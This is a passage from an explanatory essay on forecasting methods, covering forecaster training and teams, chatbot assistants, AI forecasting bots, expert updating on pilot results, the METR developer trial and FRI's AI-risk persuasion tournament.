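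It would also take many questions to show from outcomes which of the two forecasts is more accurate. If one forecaster gives every event a 0.1% chance, another gives each a one-in-a-million chance, and none of the events happens, it takes about 3,000 independent events to favour the lower forecasts by 20 to 1. The gap in FRI's surveys is easier to test in principle, because about 150 non-events would favour 1 in 30 million over 2% just as strongly. But AI extinction by 2100 is a single event. If it happened, nobody would be left to score the forecasts, and if humanity survived, that would favour the lower forecast by only 1.02 to 1.

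For questions like this, FRI has used reciprocal scoring, which pays people for predicting what another group will forecast. Karger described an experiment in which 1,500 members of the public answered short-range questions. A third had no incentive for accuracy, a third earned money under a proper scoring rule, and a third earned money for predicting superforecasters' answers. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the unpaid group. Reciprocal scoring is useful for motivating people, but it can't show which format is right. If answering in percentages inflates the superforecasters' answers, participants do best by predicting the inflated answers.

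Questions with known but unfamiliar answers, such as the chance of being killed by a falling fridge, offer a more direct test. Pavel Atanasov has led a large FRI experiment on how people forecast low- and medium-probability events. By September 2024, early results suggested that some elicitation formats produced more accurate forecasts of rare events than others. Karger did not name the formats, and cautioned that the team had data from only a few hundred people and that the result might not hold up.

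The test questions have to mix rare events with fairly common ones, and respondents should not be told which are which. If all the true answers are tiny, any format that lowers people's estimates will tend to look accurate, including one that would turn a justified 5% into one in a million.

Karger also suggests working up to extinction through intermediate questions, such as the chance that lightning will kill a random person fifty years from now. Past frequencies help with that question, but less than they do for this year's deaths, because technology may change the risk. Such tests could show which format best lets people express a small probability, but not whether the experts' beliefs about AI are right. Karger accepts that going from risks with a known frequency to risks without one is difficult.

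## Training, teams and AI assistants for forecasters

Researchers can score forecasts about elections, wars and prices within months, but they can't use outcomes to test which format gives better forecasts of human extinction. From 2011 to 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, sponsored forecasting tournaments with questions about near-term events. Five university teams competed, and the Good Judgment Project, based at the University of Pennsylvania, produced the most accurate forecasts in each of the first two years.

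The project's researchers also experimented on their own forecasters, randomly assigning some to receive training or teammates, then used the outcomes to see whether the help had worked. This help was more general than an informational treatment because it contained no facts about the events being forecast.

### An hour of training

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years of the tournament. The forecasters were volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree, and 83% were men. They answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012. There were 199 scored questions, which stayed open for 102 days on average, and forecasters could change their answers until a question closed. The project paid everyone the same for taking part, so the only reward for accuracy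 was a place on a leaderboard.

In the first year, 1,593 people were randomly assigned to nine groups, which combined three training options with three ways of working. Some groups had no training, and the rest took a module of about 45 minutes, either on imagining a wider variety of futures or on probability. Another 653 people traded in prediction markets.

In the probability module, people were taught to begin with a reference class, a set of similar past events, and find out how often the outcome had occurred. To estimate the chance that a prime minister will lose office within three months, for example, they would start with how often prime ministers lose office in a three-month period, and only then consider the latest scandal. They were also taught to average the estimates of models, polls and expert panels, and to watch for overconfidence and other common errors.

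Probability training improved accuracy more than scenario training did, and both were better than no training. In the second year, the researchers kept only the probability module, which again improved accuracy among 943 people who were not in the markets.

Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, studied the training over all four years. The researchers revised it each year but kept it to an hour or less. It covered base rates, averaging independent evidence, and how much to change a forecast when new evidence arrives. Trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than the control group's each year.

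That is a good result for an hour of training, but the researchers tested the module as a whole, so we don't know whether base rates, averaging or something else produced it. People who stayed for another year remained in the same condition, and the analysis left out anyone who attempted 30 questions or fewer. If training affected who stayed or how many questions they attempted, the groups were no longer strictly comparable.

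AI experts could easily take the same hour of training before a survey. The training would probably help them most with questions about next year's benchmark scores or chip sales, where they can find a reference class of similar past events. To forecast when machines will outperform people at everything, they would first have to agree on what counts as a similar event.

### Working alone or in teams

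In the first year, Mellers and colleagues compared people who worked alone, people who worked alone but could see how others' forecasts were distributed, and teams of up to 25 who exchanged news and arguments on a website. Seeing others' forecasts improved accuracy, and working in a team improved it more.

The second year dropped the middle condition and added elite teams of superforecasters. The scores below use Brier's original scale from 0 to 2, on which answering 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.50.

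| Second-year group | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

People who worked alone without training began only slightly better than a coin flip. Training improved their score by 0.02 to 0.04, and being on a team improved it by 0.07 to 0.10. Training made little consistent difference within teams, perhaps because untrained members picked up the same habits from their teammates.

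These averages are rough because forecasters chose which questions to answer, so in the main analysis the researchers compared each score with other people's scores on the same question. Training and teams still helped, even after the researchers adjusted for how early people made their first forecast and how often they revised it.

The improvement of 0.07 to 0.10 may not come from discussion alone, because teams also received coaching on how to explain a forecast and criticise one constructively. Within teams, members who commented more were more accurate, but they may have been more motivated to begin with.

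Mellers and colleagues found that training, teams and elite teams each improved both calibration and resolution, so the better scores didn't come only from reducing overconfidence.

### Choosing superforecasters

After the first year, the researchers took the five most accurate people from each of twelve groups, including the prediction markets. They put these 60 superforecasters, roughly the top 2%, into five teams of twelve.

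In the second year, the 60 beat every other group by a wide margin, and in the last week of a question their score was less than half that of the ordinary teams. With more than 2,000 entrants, some people will do very well by luck, but if luck alone explained the 60's first-year results, they would have fallen back to the average. The project selected new top performers each year, and *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers and colleagues, 2015) reports that the expected fall did not occur in either of two consecutive years.

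Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that, by one measure from that research, superforecasters were as good at telling which events would happen 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters were at 60 days.

Mellers and colleagues (2015), in *The psychology of intelligence analysis*, studied more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants. The more accurate forecasters tended to score higher on tests of cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness, and to have had training or worked in a team.

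Forecasting skill clearly exists, but it is harder to say how much of the superforecasters' lead came from it, because the 60 best forecasters were also put in teams with one another. To separate the effect of skill from that of better teammates, the researchers would have had to leave a random half of them in ordinary teams. An institute that hires individual superforecasters and has them work alone may therefore get less than the published scores suggest. Superforecasters also showed their skill on questions lasting a few months, and they have since badly underestimated some advances in AI.

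The tournament data also provided evidence that fine distinctions between probabilities are meaningful. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, rounded nearly 900,000 of the forecasts to coarse categories, like the verbal scales ("unlikely", "very likely") that intelligence analysts use. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate than the originals.

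Rounding reduces accuracy most when a forecaster has good reason to be confident. Suppose a calibrated forecaster says 3%, and an analyst replaces this with 17%, the midpoint of the lowest of three equal categories. The expected score on the 0-to-2 scale worsens from 0.058 to 0.096, an increase of 64%. If the forecaster had said 25%, the same rounding would raise it by only 4%. Surveys that offer experts a short list of verbal options therefore lose the most information from the most knowledgeable experts.

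### A chatbot as assistant

A language model can offer the same sort of advice as the training module and can also discuss the actual question. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) tested this in November 2023 on people they recruited online. They had 991 participants after excluding those who failed an attention check or never used their assistant.

Everyone forecast six quantities for the end of December, including an index of transport shares, the number of migrants crossing the Mediterranean and the number of AI papers on a research website. Everyone also had a chatbot to consult, but the researchers randomly assigned three different ones:

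- a good assistant, which was GPT-4 Turbo with instructions to reason like a superforecaster, starting from base rates and giving ranges
- a poor assistant, which was the same model with instructions to be overconfident and ignore base rates
- a control assistant, which was an older and much weaker model with instructions not to forecast at all.

When the researchers asked both versions of GPT-4 Turbo for direct forecasts, the poor assistant was further from the truth than the good one on all six questions. It overestimated the number of migrants by 471% (the good one was 20% too high) and the number of AI papers by 322% (the good one was 55% too low).

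The researchers divided each person's absolute error by the spread of errors in the control group so that they could average across questions.

| Assistant | Average error, six questions | Average error without the bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Good | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Poor | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Over all six questions, the good assistant reduced error by 24% and the poor one by 28%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The poor assistant did as well as the good one mostly because of one question, about the computing power of the bitcoin network, which many people seem to have confused with the price of a bitcoin. The median answer in the poor assistant's group was 100,000 times higher than in the others, which happened to bring it closer to the truth. Without that question, the good assistant reduced error by 41% and the poor one by 29%, a statistically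 significant difference. But the researchers decided to drop the question after seeing the data, so a new experiment is needed to confirm this ranking.

Either way, people did better with bad advice than with no forecasting advice. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest the conversation itself may have helped by making people think in numbers and consider uncertainty.

It seems at least as likely that the assistant helped simply because many participants had no idea of the right order of magnitude, which even a poor assistant could supply. Before the researchers trimmed extreme answers, the groups' average errors differed by up to a factor of 1,000 on some questions. A forecast that is 322% too high is a great help to someone who would otherwise have been wrong by a factor of 100.

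If that is right, specialists should gain much less from such an assistant on questions in their own field. Even specialists disagree by orders of magnitude about the risk of extinction, but the assistant has no known answer to give them.

The experiment had plenty of participants but only six questions, all about the same month, so another six might have given a different result. The control group used a weak chatbot rather than no chatbot, so we can't tell whether people with an assistant forecast better than people with only a search engine. The experiment also couldn't test calibration, because participants gave single numbers for these questions. Participants with more forecasting skill improved as much as the others, but the researchers measured skill with only three short questions.

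### Where AI forecasters stand now

These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models have improved so much. Schoenegger and colleagues mention an earlier tournament in which GPT-4, forecasting alone, did far worse than the median of a human crowd and not reliably better than guessing. Since 2024 the forecasting platform Metaculus has regularly compared AI systems, or bots, with professional forecasters it chooses for their record on the site.

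*FutureEval Spring Results* explains the method. Metaculus ranks the bots on one set of questions, forms a team from the top ten, and compares that team's combined forecasts with those of ten professionals on different questions. This prevents a bot from joining the team through luck on the questions that count. The bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. The score for a yes-or-no question that resolves yes is

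100 × ln(bot team's probability / professionals' probability)

so a score of −20 means that the bots gave what happened about 18% less probability than the professionals did.

| Season | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

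The summer figures come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The professionals' lead of 0.26 points was far from significant (p = 0.935), but that doesn't prove the two teams were equal. In the spring, with 99 shared questions, the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.9 to 2.4, so the bots could have been about 5% worse or 2% better. The best individual professionals were still ahead. They took the top four places in the summer and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring.

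Other comparisons are at least as favourable to AI. According to Hindustan Times, a bot won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time in September 2026, and other bots came second and fifth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result from the institute's own benchmark in July.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts and so has an interest in the answer, disputes the ForecastBench result. Its *Not So Fast* objects that many of the questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are unlike the novel problems clients bring. It adds that some models may just copy prediction markets, since one older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market's. *The copier line* gives the copying objection some support, reporting that 442 of the 527 forecasters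 on ForecastBench scored worse than the displayed market price and none demonstrably beat it. Copying a good price is sensible, but it doesn't help with questions that have no market, including most of those researchers put to AI experts.

*A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (Bright Line Watch, 2026) compares political forecasts from experts, the Metaculus community and three AI forecasters, Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch. Bright Line Watch, a group that monitors American democracy, surveyed 568 political scientists in July 2026 about six possible events. In earlier years the experts had expected more bad events than occurred, so the group also adjusted their median forecasts to account for this.

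All the forecasters agreed that a suspension of habeas corpus in 2027–2028 was unlikely, with probabilities from 4% to 11%. They disagreed about whether at least two losing candidates in competitive races for governor or senator would refuse to concede in 2026. The adjusted expert forecast was 14% and the Metaculus forecast was 17%, but the AI forecasts ranged from 26% to 42%. They also disagreed about whether an official would tell law enforcement not to enforce a court order in 2027–2028. The Metaculus forecast was 45%, while the adjusted expert and AI forecasts ranged from 11% to 24%.

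Nobody can score these forecasts yet, and some were made as much as eight weeks apart, according to Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026). A wider comparison with Metaculus covered 26 questions about 2025–2026. On one of them, two AI systems put the chance that a senior military leader would join an election campaign at 99% and 100%, while Metaculus users put it at 7%. The systems had found that a former vice admiral's candidacy already met the resolution criteria, and Metaculus resolved the question as yes. FutureSearch identified a second overlooked event in the same way. But on four other questions, at least one system gave a high probability because of past events that Bright Line Watch did not think met the criteria. An organiser could use such a system to check questions before experts see them, if a person reviews its findings.

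### Experts who consult the same models

Experts answering a survey in 2026 may well ask a language model first. According to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), whose writer works with Preseen, top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. If many members of a panel use similar models, averaging their forecasts may cancel fewer of their errors.

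Schoenegger and colleagues looked for this by comparing the groups' median forecasts. Across all six questions, the poor assistant's group had the most accurate medians. Without the bitcoin question, the error of its medians was 0.28, against 0.15 for the control group and 0.11 for the good assistant's group. So on those five questions, the poor assistant made individuals more accurate on average but their combined forecast much less accurate. This is probably because the control group's wild guesses fell on both sides of the truth, while the poor assistant's forecasts were always too high. The researchers draw no firm conclusion because so much depends on one question, but the result shows that improving individual forecasts doesn't guarantee an accurate combined forecast.

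The trade-off is easy to calculate. If n experts have unbiased errors with standard deviation σ, and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of the panel's average error is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

If the forecast errors of 20 experts have a standard deviation of 10 points and a correlation of 0.1, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 3.8 points. If a shared assistant cut each expert's standard deviation to 7 points but raised the correlation to 0.5, the average's standard deviation would rise to 5.1 points. The panel would be a third worse even though every expert had improved. If the correlation rose only to 0.2, the average's standard deviation would fall slightly, to 3.4 points.

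An experiment on the models themselves also suggests that variety matters. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) had groups of three language models forecast 202 questions that had resolved after the models' training ended. Each model answered alone, then read the others' forecasts and reasons and answered again. Some groups combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while others had three copies of one model. In some groups all three models had the same background information, and in others each had a different part of it.

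| Group | Log score before discussion | Log score after |
|---|---|---|
| Different models, same information | 0.501 | 0.481 |
| Different models, different information | 0.475 | 0.453 |
| Copies of one model, same information | 0.525 | 0.545 |
| Copies of one model, different information | 0.517 | 0.525 |

Lower values are better. Discussion improved the forecasts of mixed groups by about 4% but did not improve those of groups made up of copies of one model. Only the result in the top row was significant (p = 0.017), and it is only suggestive because there were four tests and no correction for multiple testing. The pattern is still plausible, because copies of a model have the same training and probably make the same mistakes, so they gain little from discussion. Researchers who replace a human panel with many runs of one model face the same problem.

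Schneider and Schramm expected the exchange of information to explain much of the benefit of discussion, but the extra information didn't reliably improve the models' forecasts even before discussion. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the three forecasting models, produced this information by summarising Metaculus comments. For the mixed groups, full information improved the log score by 0.038, with a standard error of 0.039. This is compatible with no effect, but also with an improvement of 0.11, which would be far larger than the benefit of discussion. The summaries may have left out the information that mattered. Background that looks relevant doesn't necessarily improve a forecast, whether a person or a model reads it.

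None of these experiments tested specialists who share an assistant. Researchers could test this by randomly giving some members of a panel the same model, others a variety of models and the rest none, then scoring both the individual and the combined forecasts on questions that resolve early. Until then, organisers can at least ask experts which models they used and collect a private estimate before any consultation during the survey. That estimate will be less independent than it looks if the experts have spent the previous month reading the same model's summaries of the evidence.

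## Telling forecasters that a pilot found no effect

Researchers can give forecasters the result of an earlier study of the same question instead of general training or a chatbot. If a pilot found no effect, forecasters should usually lower their forecasts for the full trial, and by how much depends on how precise the pilot was. Ahrenshop, Golden and colleagues (2023), in *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial*, studied whether forecasters respond to this kind of information. They could also compare the forecasts with the trial's results to check whether the information made the forecasts more accurate.

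### Recorded calls from politicians

Three of the four researchers had run the trial in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, a province of Pakistan. Members of the provincial assembly recorded messages, which an automated system played to constituents over the phone. Some messages came with a question people could answer by pressing a key. In a follow-up call, some households heard what the politician had done in response to people's answers, while others heard only a generic thank-you.

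The 280 forecasters were 148 faculty members, 77 graduate students, 16 postdoctoral fellows and 39 other research staff. They forecast take-up, meaning the share of households that would answer the phone and the share of those that would answer the question. They also forecast how much the calls would change people's opinions of the politician, their opinions of the government and their readiness to hold the politician accountable. They gave these effects in standard deviations, so 0.1 means a tenth of the typical spread between people.

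The researchers randomly assigned half of the forecasters to estimate take-up before the effects and the other half to estimate it afterwards. Separately, they randomly assigned half to read a short notice about the pilot before estimating the effects. These forecasters learned that the programme had grown out of a 2016 pilot with one politician and 1,200 households, and saw a map of where the pilot and the full trial took place, but did not learn the pilot's results. All forecasters saw the results, which showed no significant effect on any of the three opinions, only after giving a first forecast of the effects, and could then revise that forecast.

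This order matters because Ahrenshop and colleagues say in their abstract that forecasters did not respond to information about a pilot with null results. When people first forecast the effects, the researchers had randomised only whether they were told that a pilot had taken place. They expected this information to make people more optimistic, since funders rarely pay to expand a programme that has failed. The take-up forecasts were the only ones made when some people had just learned of the null result and others did not know about it.

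The notice made no clear difference to the forecasts of the effects, and neither did thinking about take-up first. These averages, calculated from the published regressions, cover all three opinions:

| Before forecasting the effects, people had | People | Forecast effect of the first call | Forecast effect of the responsive follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| done neither | 64 | 0.064 | 0.073 |
| read about the pilot | 72 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
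| forecast take-up | 76 | 0.067 | 0.081 |
| done both | 68 | 0.074 | 0.088 |

The researchers had expected people who thought about take-up first would remember that many households ignore such calls, and so would forecast smaller effects. If anything, their forecasts were slightly larger.

All four groups were too optimistic, because the full trial found almost nothing:

| Effect | Pilot | Full trial | Average forecast |
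|---|---|---|---|
| First call, on opinion of the politician | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| First call, on opinion of the government | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| First call, on accountability | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Responsive follow-up, on opinion of the politician | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.10 |
| Responsive follow-up, on opinion of the government | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Responsive follow-up, on accountability | 0.05 | −0.01 | 0.06 |

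### What the bad news changed

People who had seen the pilot's null result forecast lower take-up than people who had not. They expected 46% of households to answer the phone, compared with 51%, and 47% of those households to answer the question, compared with 55%. Both differences were statistically significant.

Of the people called, 73% answered the phone, and 24% of those answered the question. News of the null result therefore moved the average forecast for the phone five points further from the truth and the average forecast for the question eight points closer. Forecasters seem to have taken the null result as a reason to lower their forecasts across the board. Those who saw it had also forecast the effects beforehand, which may explain part of the differences.

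The finding that experts resisted the news comes from grouping these forecasts by how familiar people said they were with research on using information technology to improve governance. About half (138 people) said they were familiar or very familiar.

| Forecast | Had not seen the null result | Had seen it | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering the phone, familiar | 54% | 49% | 73% |
| Answering the phone, unfamiliar | 49% | 43% | 73% |
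| Answering the question, familiar | 53% | 53% | 24% |
| Answering the question, unfamiliar | 56% | 40% | 24% |

On the question, the less familiar group lowered its forecast by 16 points, while the self-declared experts didn't change theirs. That difference is hard to attribute to chance, even allowing for the article's other subgroup comparisons. But on answering the phone, the experts reacted about as much as everyone else, and their forecasts were slightly more accurate both with and without the pilot result. Because the experts were less responsive on only one of the two forecasts, the evidence that they are "especially unresponsive" is weaker than the abstract suggests.

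In the article's text, 4 is the most familiar point on the scale, but in a figure caption it is the least familiar. The caption is probably wrong. But if the researchers coded the answers backwards, the self-declared experts would be the group that responded, so the coding is worth checking against the public data.

### Were the forecasters wrong to hold firm?

Ahrenshop and colleagues conclude that experts are strongly attached to the belief that such programmes work. The study may instead have been too small to detect a response. They calculate that it could detect a shift of about 0.02 standard deviations in the forecasts of the effects, which they call small. That would be a small effect on voters, but it is almost a third of the average forecast. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of the notice about the pilot runs from roughly −0.012 to 0.012, so the study could easily have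 missed a change of a tenth in the average forecast. But low power can't explain why the experts' forecast for the question stayed at 53%, because the same sample was large enough to show a clear drop among the other forecasters.

A better defence is that the pilot was weak evidence about whether the calls worked. If half of its 1,200 households received calls, the standard error of each estimate would have been about 0.058. If the true effect was 0.067, the forecasters' average prediction for the first call, the pilot would have found a statistically significant effect only about a fifth of the time. The probability of a null result was therefore 79% if the calls had that effect and 95% if they had none, a likelihood ratio of 0.83. Someone who had thought an effect of that size and no effect equally likely should have lowered the probability of an effect only from 50% to 45%.

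The pilot's estimates for the first call averaged 0.053, close to what the forecasters already expected, so anyone who looked at them had even less reason to revise that forecast. The estimates for the responsive follow-up averaged 0.03, compared with a forecast of 0.08, so lowering that forecast somewhat would have been sensible.

A null effect is also a poor guide to take-up, because a message can fail to change anyone's mind even if everyone listens to it. Most households did answer the phone. The researchers considered that forecasters might expect *higher* take-up after a null pilot if they assumed the team had fixed whatever went wrong. The stronger criticism of the self-declared experts is that they expected over half of the people who picked up to answer the question at all, when take-up in earlier trials using such technology to encourage political engagement was in the single digits,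 according to Ahrenshop and colleagues.

They also argue that someone with no special insight should forecast an effect of zero, because published trials so often find no effect. But in their own count of trials in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2021, 25 of 74 had a null main result. Even the figure they cite for economics, about half, doesn't make zero the best forecast, because the other half found an effect. The payments also gave some forecasters little reason to choose carefully between zero and a small effect. The staff of a Pakistani research institute earned phone credit if their forecasts were within 0.2 standard deviations of the truth on average, and forecasts of 0.07 and zero would both have met that standard.

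A single trial can't show that experts are too optimistic in general, since the same forecasts would have looked good if the calls had worked. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) provides better evidence. It analyses 53,298 forecasts for 100 projects on a public prediction platform, and 66 of those projects had results. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but their average forecast was still quite a good guide to the actual effect. DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend shrinking the forecasts and giving more weight to the more accurate ones.

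So the optimism seems real, but no one has tested the claim that null results don't correct it in forecasts of effects. To test it, researchers would have to show the null result to a random half of the forecasters and only ask the other half to reconsider.

### Good news and precise news

In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) randomised the results they showed respondents. They surveyed 400 people, mostly at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, such as government programme officers, and the rest were split almost equally between aid agency staff and researchers.

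Respondents assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a programme on school enrolment, then did so again after seeing hypothetical results from two studies. One of the results was two percentage points above the person's own average forecast for a random half of respondents, and two points below it for the rest. The researchers also varied whether people saw narrow confidence intervals, wide ones or none.

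This design lets them compare each person with an ideal Bayesian who starts from the same prior and gives more weight to a precise study than to an imprecise one. People who neglect precision give the two kinds of study weights that are too similar.

Vivalt and Coville found both this neglect and a tendency for people to change their estimates more after good news than after equally surprising bad news. They calculate that the two biases could lead respondents to expect an effect almost 10% larger than the Bayesian would. Respondents also became too certain, with 95% ranges 31% narrower than the Bayesian's. They paid more attention to precision when they saw sample sizes instead of the equivalent confidence intervals, and anyone writing an information sheet can easily make that substitution.

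When a small pilot finds no effect, the two biases push forecasts in opposite directions. A forecaster who discounts bad news will react too little, while one who ignores precision will treat 1,200 households like 12,000 and react too much. The average response could therefore be modest even if forecasters are making both mistakes.

These biases did not differ significantly between policymakers, aid staff and researchers, although their starting beliefs differed a lot. Policymakers expected larger effects than researchers and were more certain of them, despite knowing the programmes less well. But their expectations were distributed much like the results of 36 real studies of payments to families who keep children in school, in which enrolment rose by an average of 4.4 points (counting only results between 0 and 10). Policymakers may therefore have been too certain rather than too optimistic,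 and the researchers' more cautious expectations may have been further from the evidence.

The size of the biases in real decisions is uncertain. Respondents were not paid more for careful answers, and some may have doubted the made-up results. Such doubt would be reasonable, but it would show up as bias in the calculations.

### Who predicts experiments well

If self-declared expertise doesn't protect against bad forecasts, organisers need another way to choose forecasters. DellaVigna and Pope compared several in *Predicting Experimental Results* (2016). They paid nearly 10,000 online workers to do a simple task under 18 conditions, such as different payments or comparisons with other workers. They told 208 academic experts the results of three conditions, to show how strongly effort responded to pay, and asked them to forecast the other 15.

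The experts' average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the results and was off by about 5% of the average score, while a typical expert was off by 8%. Averaging just five experts' forecasts gave much of the improvement. Because everyone saw the three benchmark results, the experiment can't show how much seeing them helped.

Academic rank, citations, field and work on the specific topic did not improve accuracy, although the experts had expected their highly cited colleagues to be more accurate. Full professors were, if anything, slightly worse than assistant professors, and doctoral students did at least as well as the experts.

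Undergraduates, business students and online workers made larger errors than the experts, but they were just as good at ranking the conditions by effectiveness. The online workers' combined ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with the true ranking, compared with 0.83 for the experts. Which group to ask therefore depends on whether the client needs to know the size of an effect or only which option is best.

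Forecasters who were accurate on one condition tended to be accurate on the others, especially if they were non-experts. DellaVigna and Pope used measures like this to select the top fifth of undergraduates and doctoral students, who beat the academic experts by 15% on forecasts that weren't used to select them. This agrees with the case for test questions in the classical model, although here the test measured the accuracy of single numbers instead of ranges.

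Similarly, in the larger set of projects, DellaVigna and Vivalt found that academics were slightly more accurate than others but that expertise in the relevant field made no difference. More confident forecasters were less accurate, although in the earlier experiment more confident doctoral students and non-experts had done better. Confidence is therefore not a reliable way to choose a panel.

Some training in social science seems to help forecasters a lot, and further specialisation much less. In *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy*, Grewenig, Gründler and colleagues (2026) asked 127 economists and 6,200 German households to predict the results of a large experiment on education policy. The households were far less accurate than the economists about both the average outcomes and the effects.

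### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

A trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, shows that people may not correct a bad forecast even after direct experience of what they were forecasting. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI tools for each one. Developers who used AI mainly worked with Cursor Pro, a code editor, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

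| Who estimated | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, beforehand | −39% |
| 54 machine learning experts, beforehand | −38% |
| The developers, beforehand | −24% |
| The developers, afterwards | −20% |
| Measured in the trial | +19% |

The experts had received detailed information about the design, the projects and the developers' experience with AI. Each could also earn up to $50 (about a third were offered $100), minus a deduction that grew with the square of the error. The error was measured on the ratio of time without AI to time with it, for which the experts' average forecast was about 1.6 and the right answer about 0.84. A forecast of 1.6 would have earned about $20 of the $50. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that the rule was not strictly proper, because payments could not fall below zero, but this is unlikely to have led experts who expected a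 slowdown to forecast a large speed-up.

The experts' forecasts were understandable given earlier published results. Two trials with artificial coding tasks had found time savings of 56% and 21%, and the experts' averages were almost exactly halfway between them. But the METR developers were working on large, mature projects that they knew very well, and Becker and colleagues found some evidence that AI helped less under those conditions. The experts had read about these conditions but apparently gave them too little weight. All 88 experts were forecasting the same result, so their shared error counts as one miss and is weak evidence about their calibration on other questions.

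The developers' mistake is more surprising, because they could watch themselves work. Their forecasts of how long individual tasks would take were fairly informative, with correlations of 0.64 with the actual times when AI was allowed and 0.59 when it wasn't. Yet after dozens of hours with the tools they had moved only 4 of the 43 percentage points between their first estimate and the measured result. (The comparison is rough, because the first figure comes from separate forecasts for each task and the second from one overall judgment.)

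Their experience probably gave them poor feedback. A developer who finishes a task with AI never finds out how long the same task would have taken without it. Each developer completed about 15 tasks of varying difficulty, too few to notice a 19% difference by eye. Some also reported that working with AI took less effort, which is easy to mistake for speed. An AI expert who has used the tools every day for a year may still have little evidence about how they affect productivity.

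The slowdown was measured in only 16 developers, and its size depends somewhat on the analysis. The raw averages give 34%, and adjusting for the slightly harder tasks that chance assigned to AI gives 19%. Becker and colleagues tested 21 possible explanations and could not completely rule out some influence from the experiment's design. They also stressed that better systems could soon speed up the same kind of work. The models in the trial are now well over a year old, so the 19% is not a guide to the effect of current tools. The gap between the developers' impressions and their measured times is a more lasting finding, because newer tools don't help users judge how long they would have taken without AI.

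### AI forecasts of trial results

Language models can now forecast trials too. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the plans researchers had registered before their studies and asked them to predict the effects. To prevent the models from recalling the answers, she used results first released after each model's training data ended and gave the models no web access.

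The most recent model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions from 21 papers with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers and 0.040 for always predicting zero, so zero was not a good default forecast on this sample.

The models were also much better calibrated than most of the people in the experiments on ranges. For five of the six models, between 75% and 83% of results fell inside their 80% intervals. For the oldest, GPT-5.1, 65% did.

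The sample may favour the models. Vivalt chose unusually well-documented studies and dropped about half of the possible questions because the published results didn't match them closely enough. She compared the models with simple rules, not with people answering the same questions, so the results don't show that a model would have beaten the 280 forecasters on the calls in Pakistan. The average human forecasts there were off by about 0.07 standard deviations, which is within the normal range of GPT-6 Astra's errors.

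## Exchanging arguments about AI risk

Since there is no pilot study of human extinction to show forecasters, researchers can instead show them one another's reasoning and see whether anyone's estimate changes. FRI tried this in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which rewarded participants for persuasive explanations as well as accurate forecasts.

### The persuasion tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 172 questions, mainly about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters and the rest were experts. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI risk?*, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but these figures are probably swapped, because 88 superforecasters gave forecasts of AI risk.

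Participants first made their own forecasts, then joined teams in which experts and superforecasters exchanged reasons and wrote a summary of their main arguments. In the last of the four stages, they examined other teams' forecasts and could revise their own.

FRI gave prizes for good written explanations. For forecasts about years after 2030, it also used reciprocal scoring, so participants could earn money by predicting their opponents' views on 2100 but not by changing their own.

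These were the median forecasts after all the discussion:

| Event caused by AI | By | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (over 10% of people die within five years) | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| | 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| | 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| | 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| | 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

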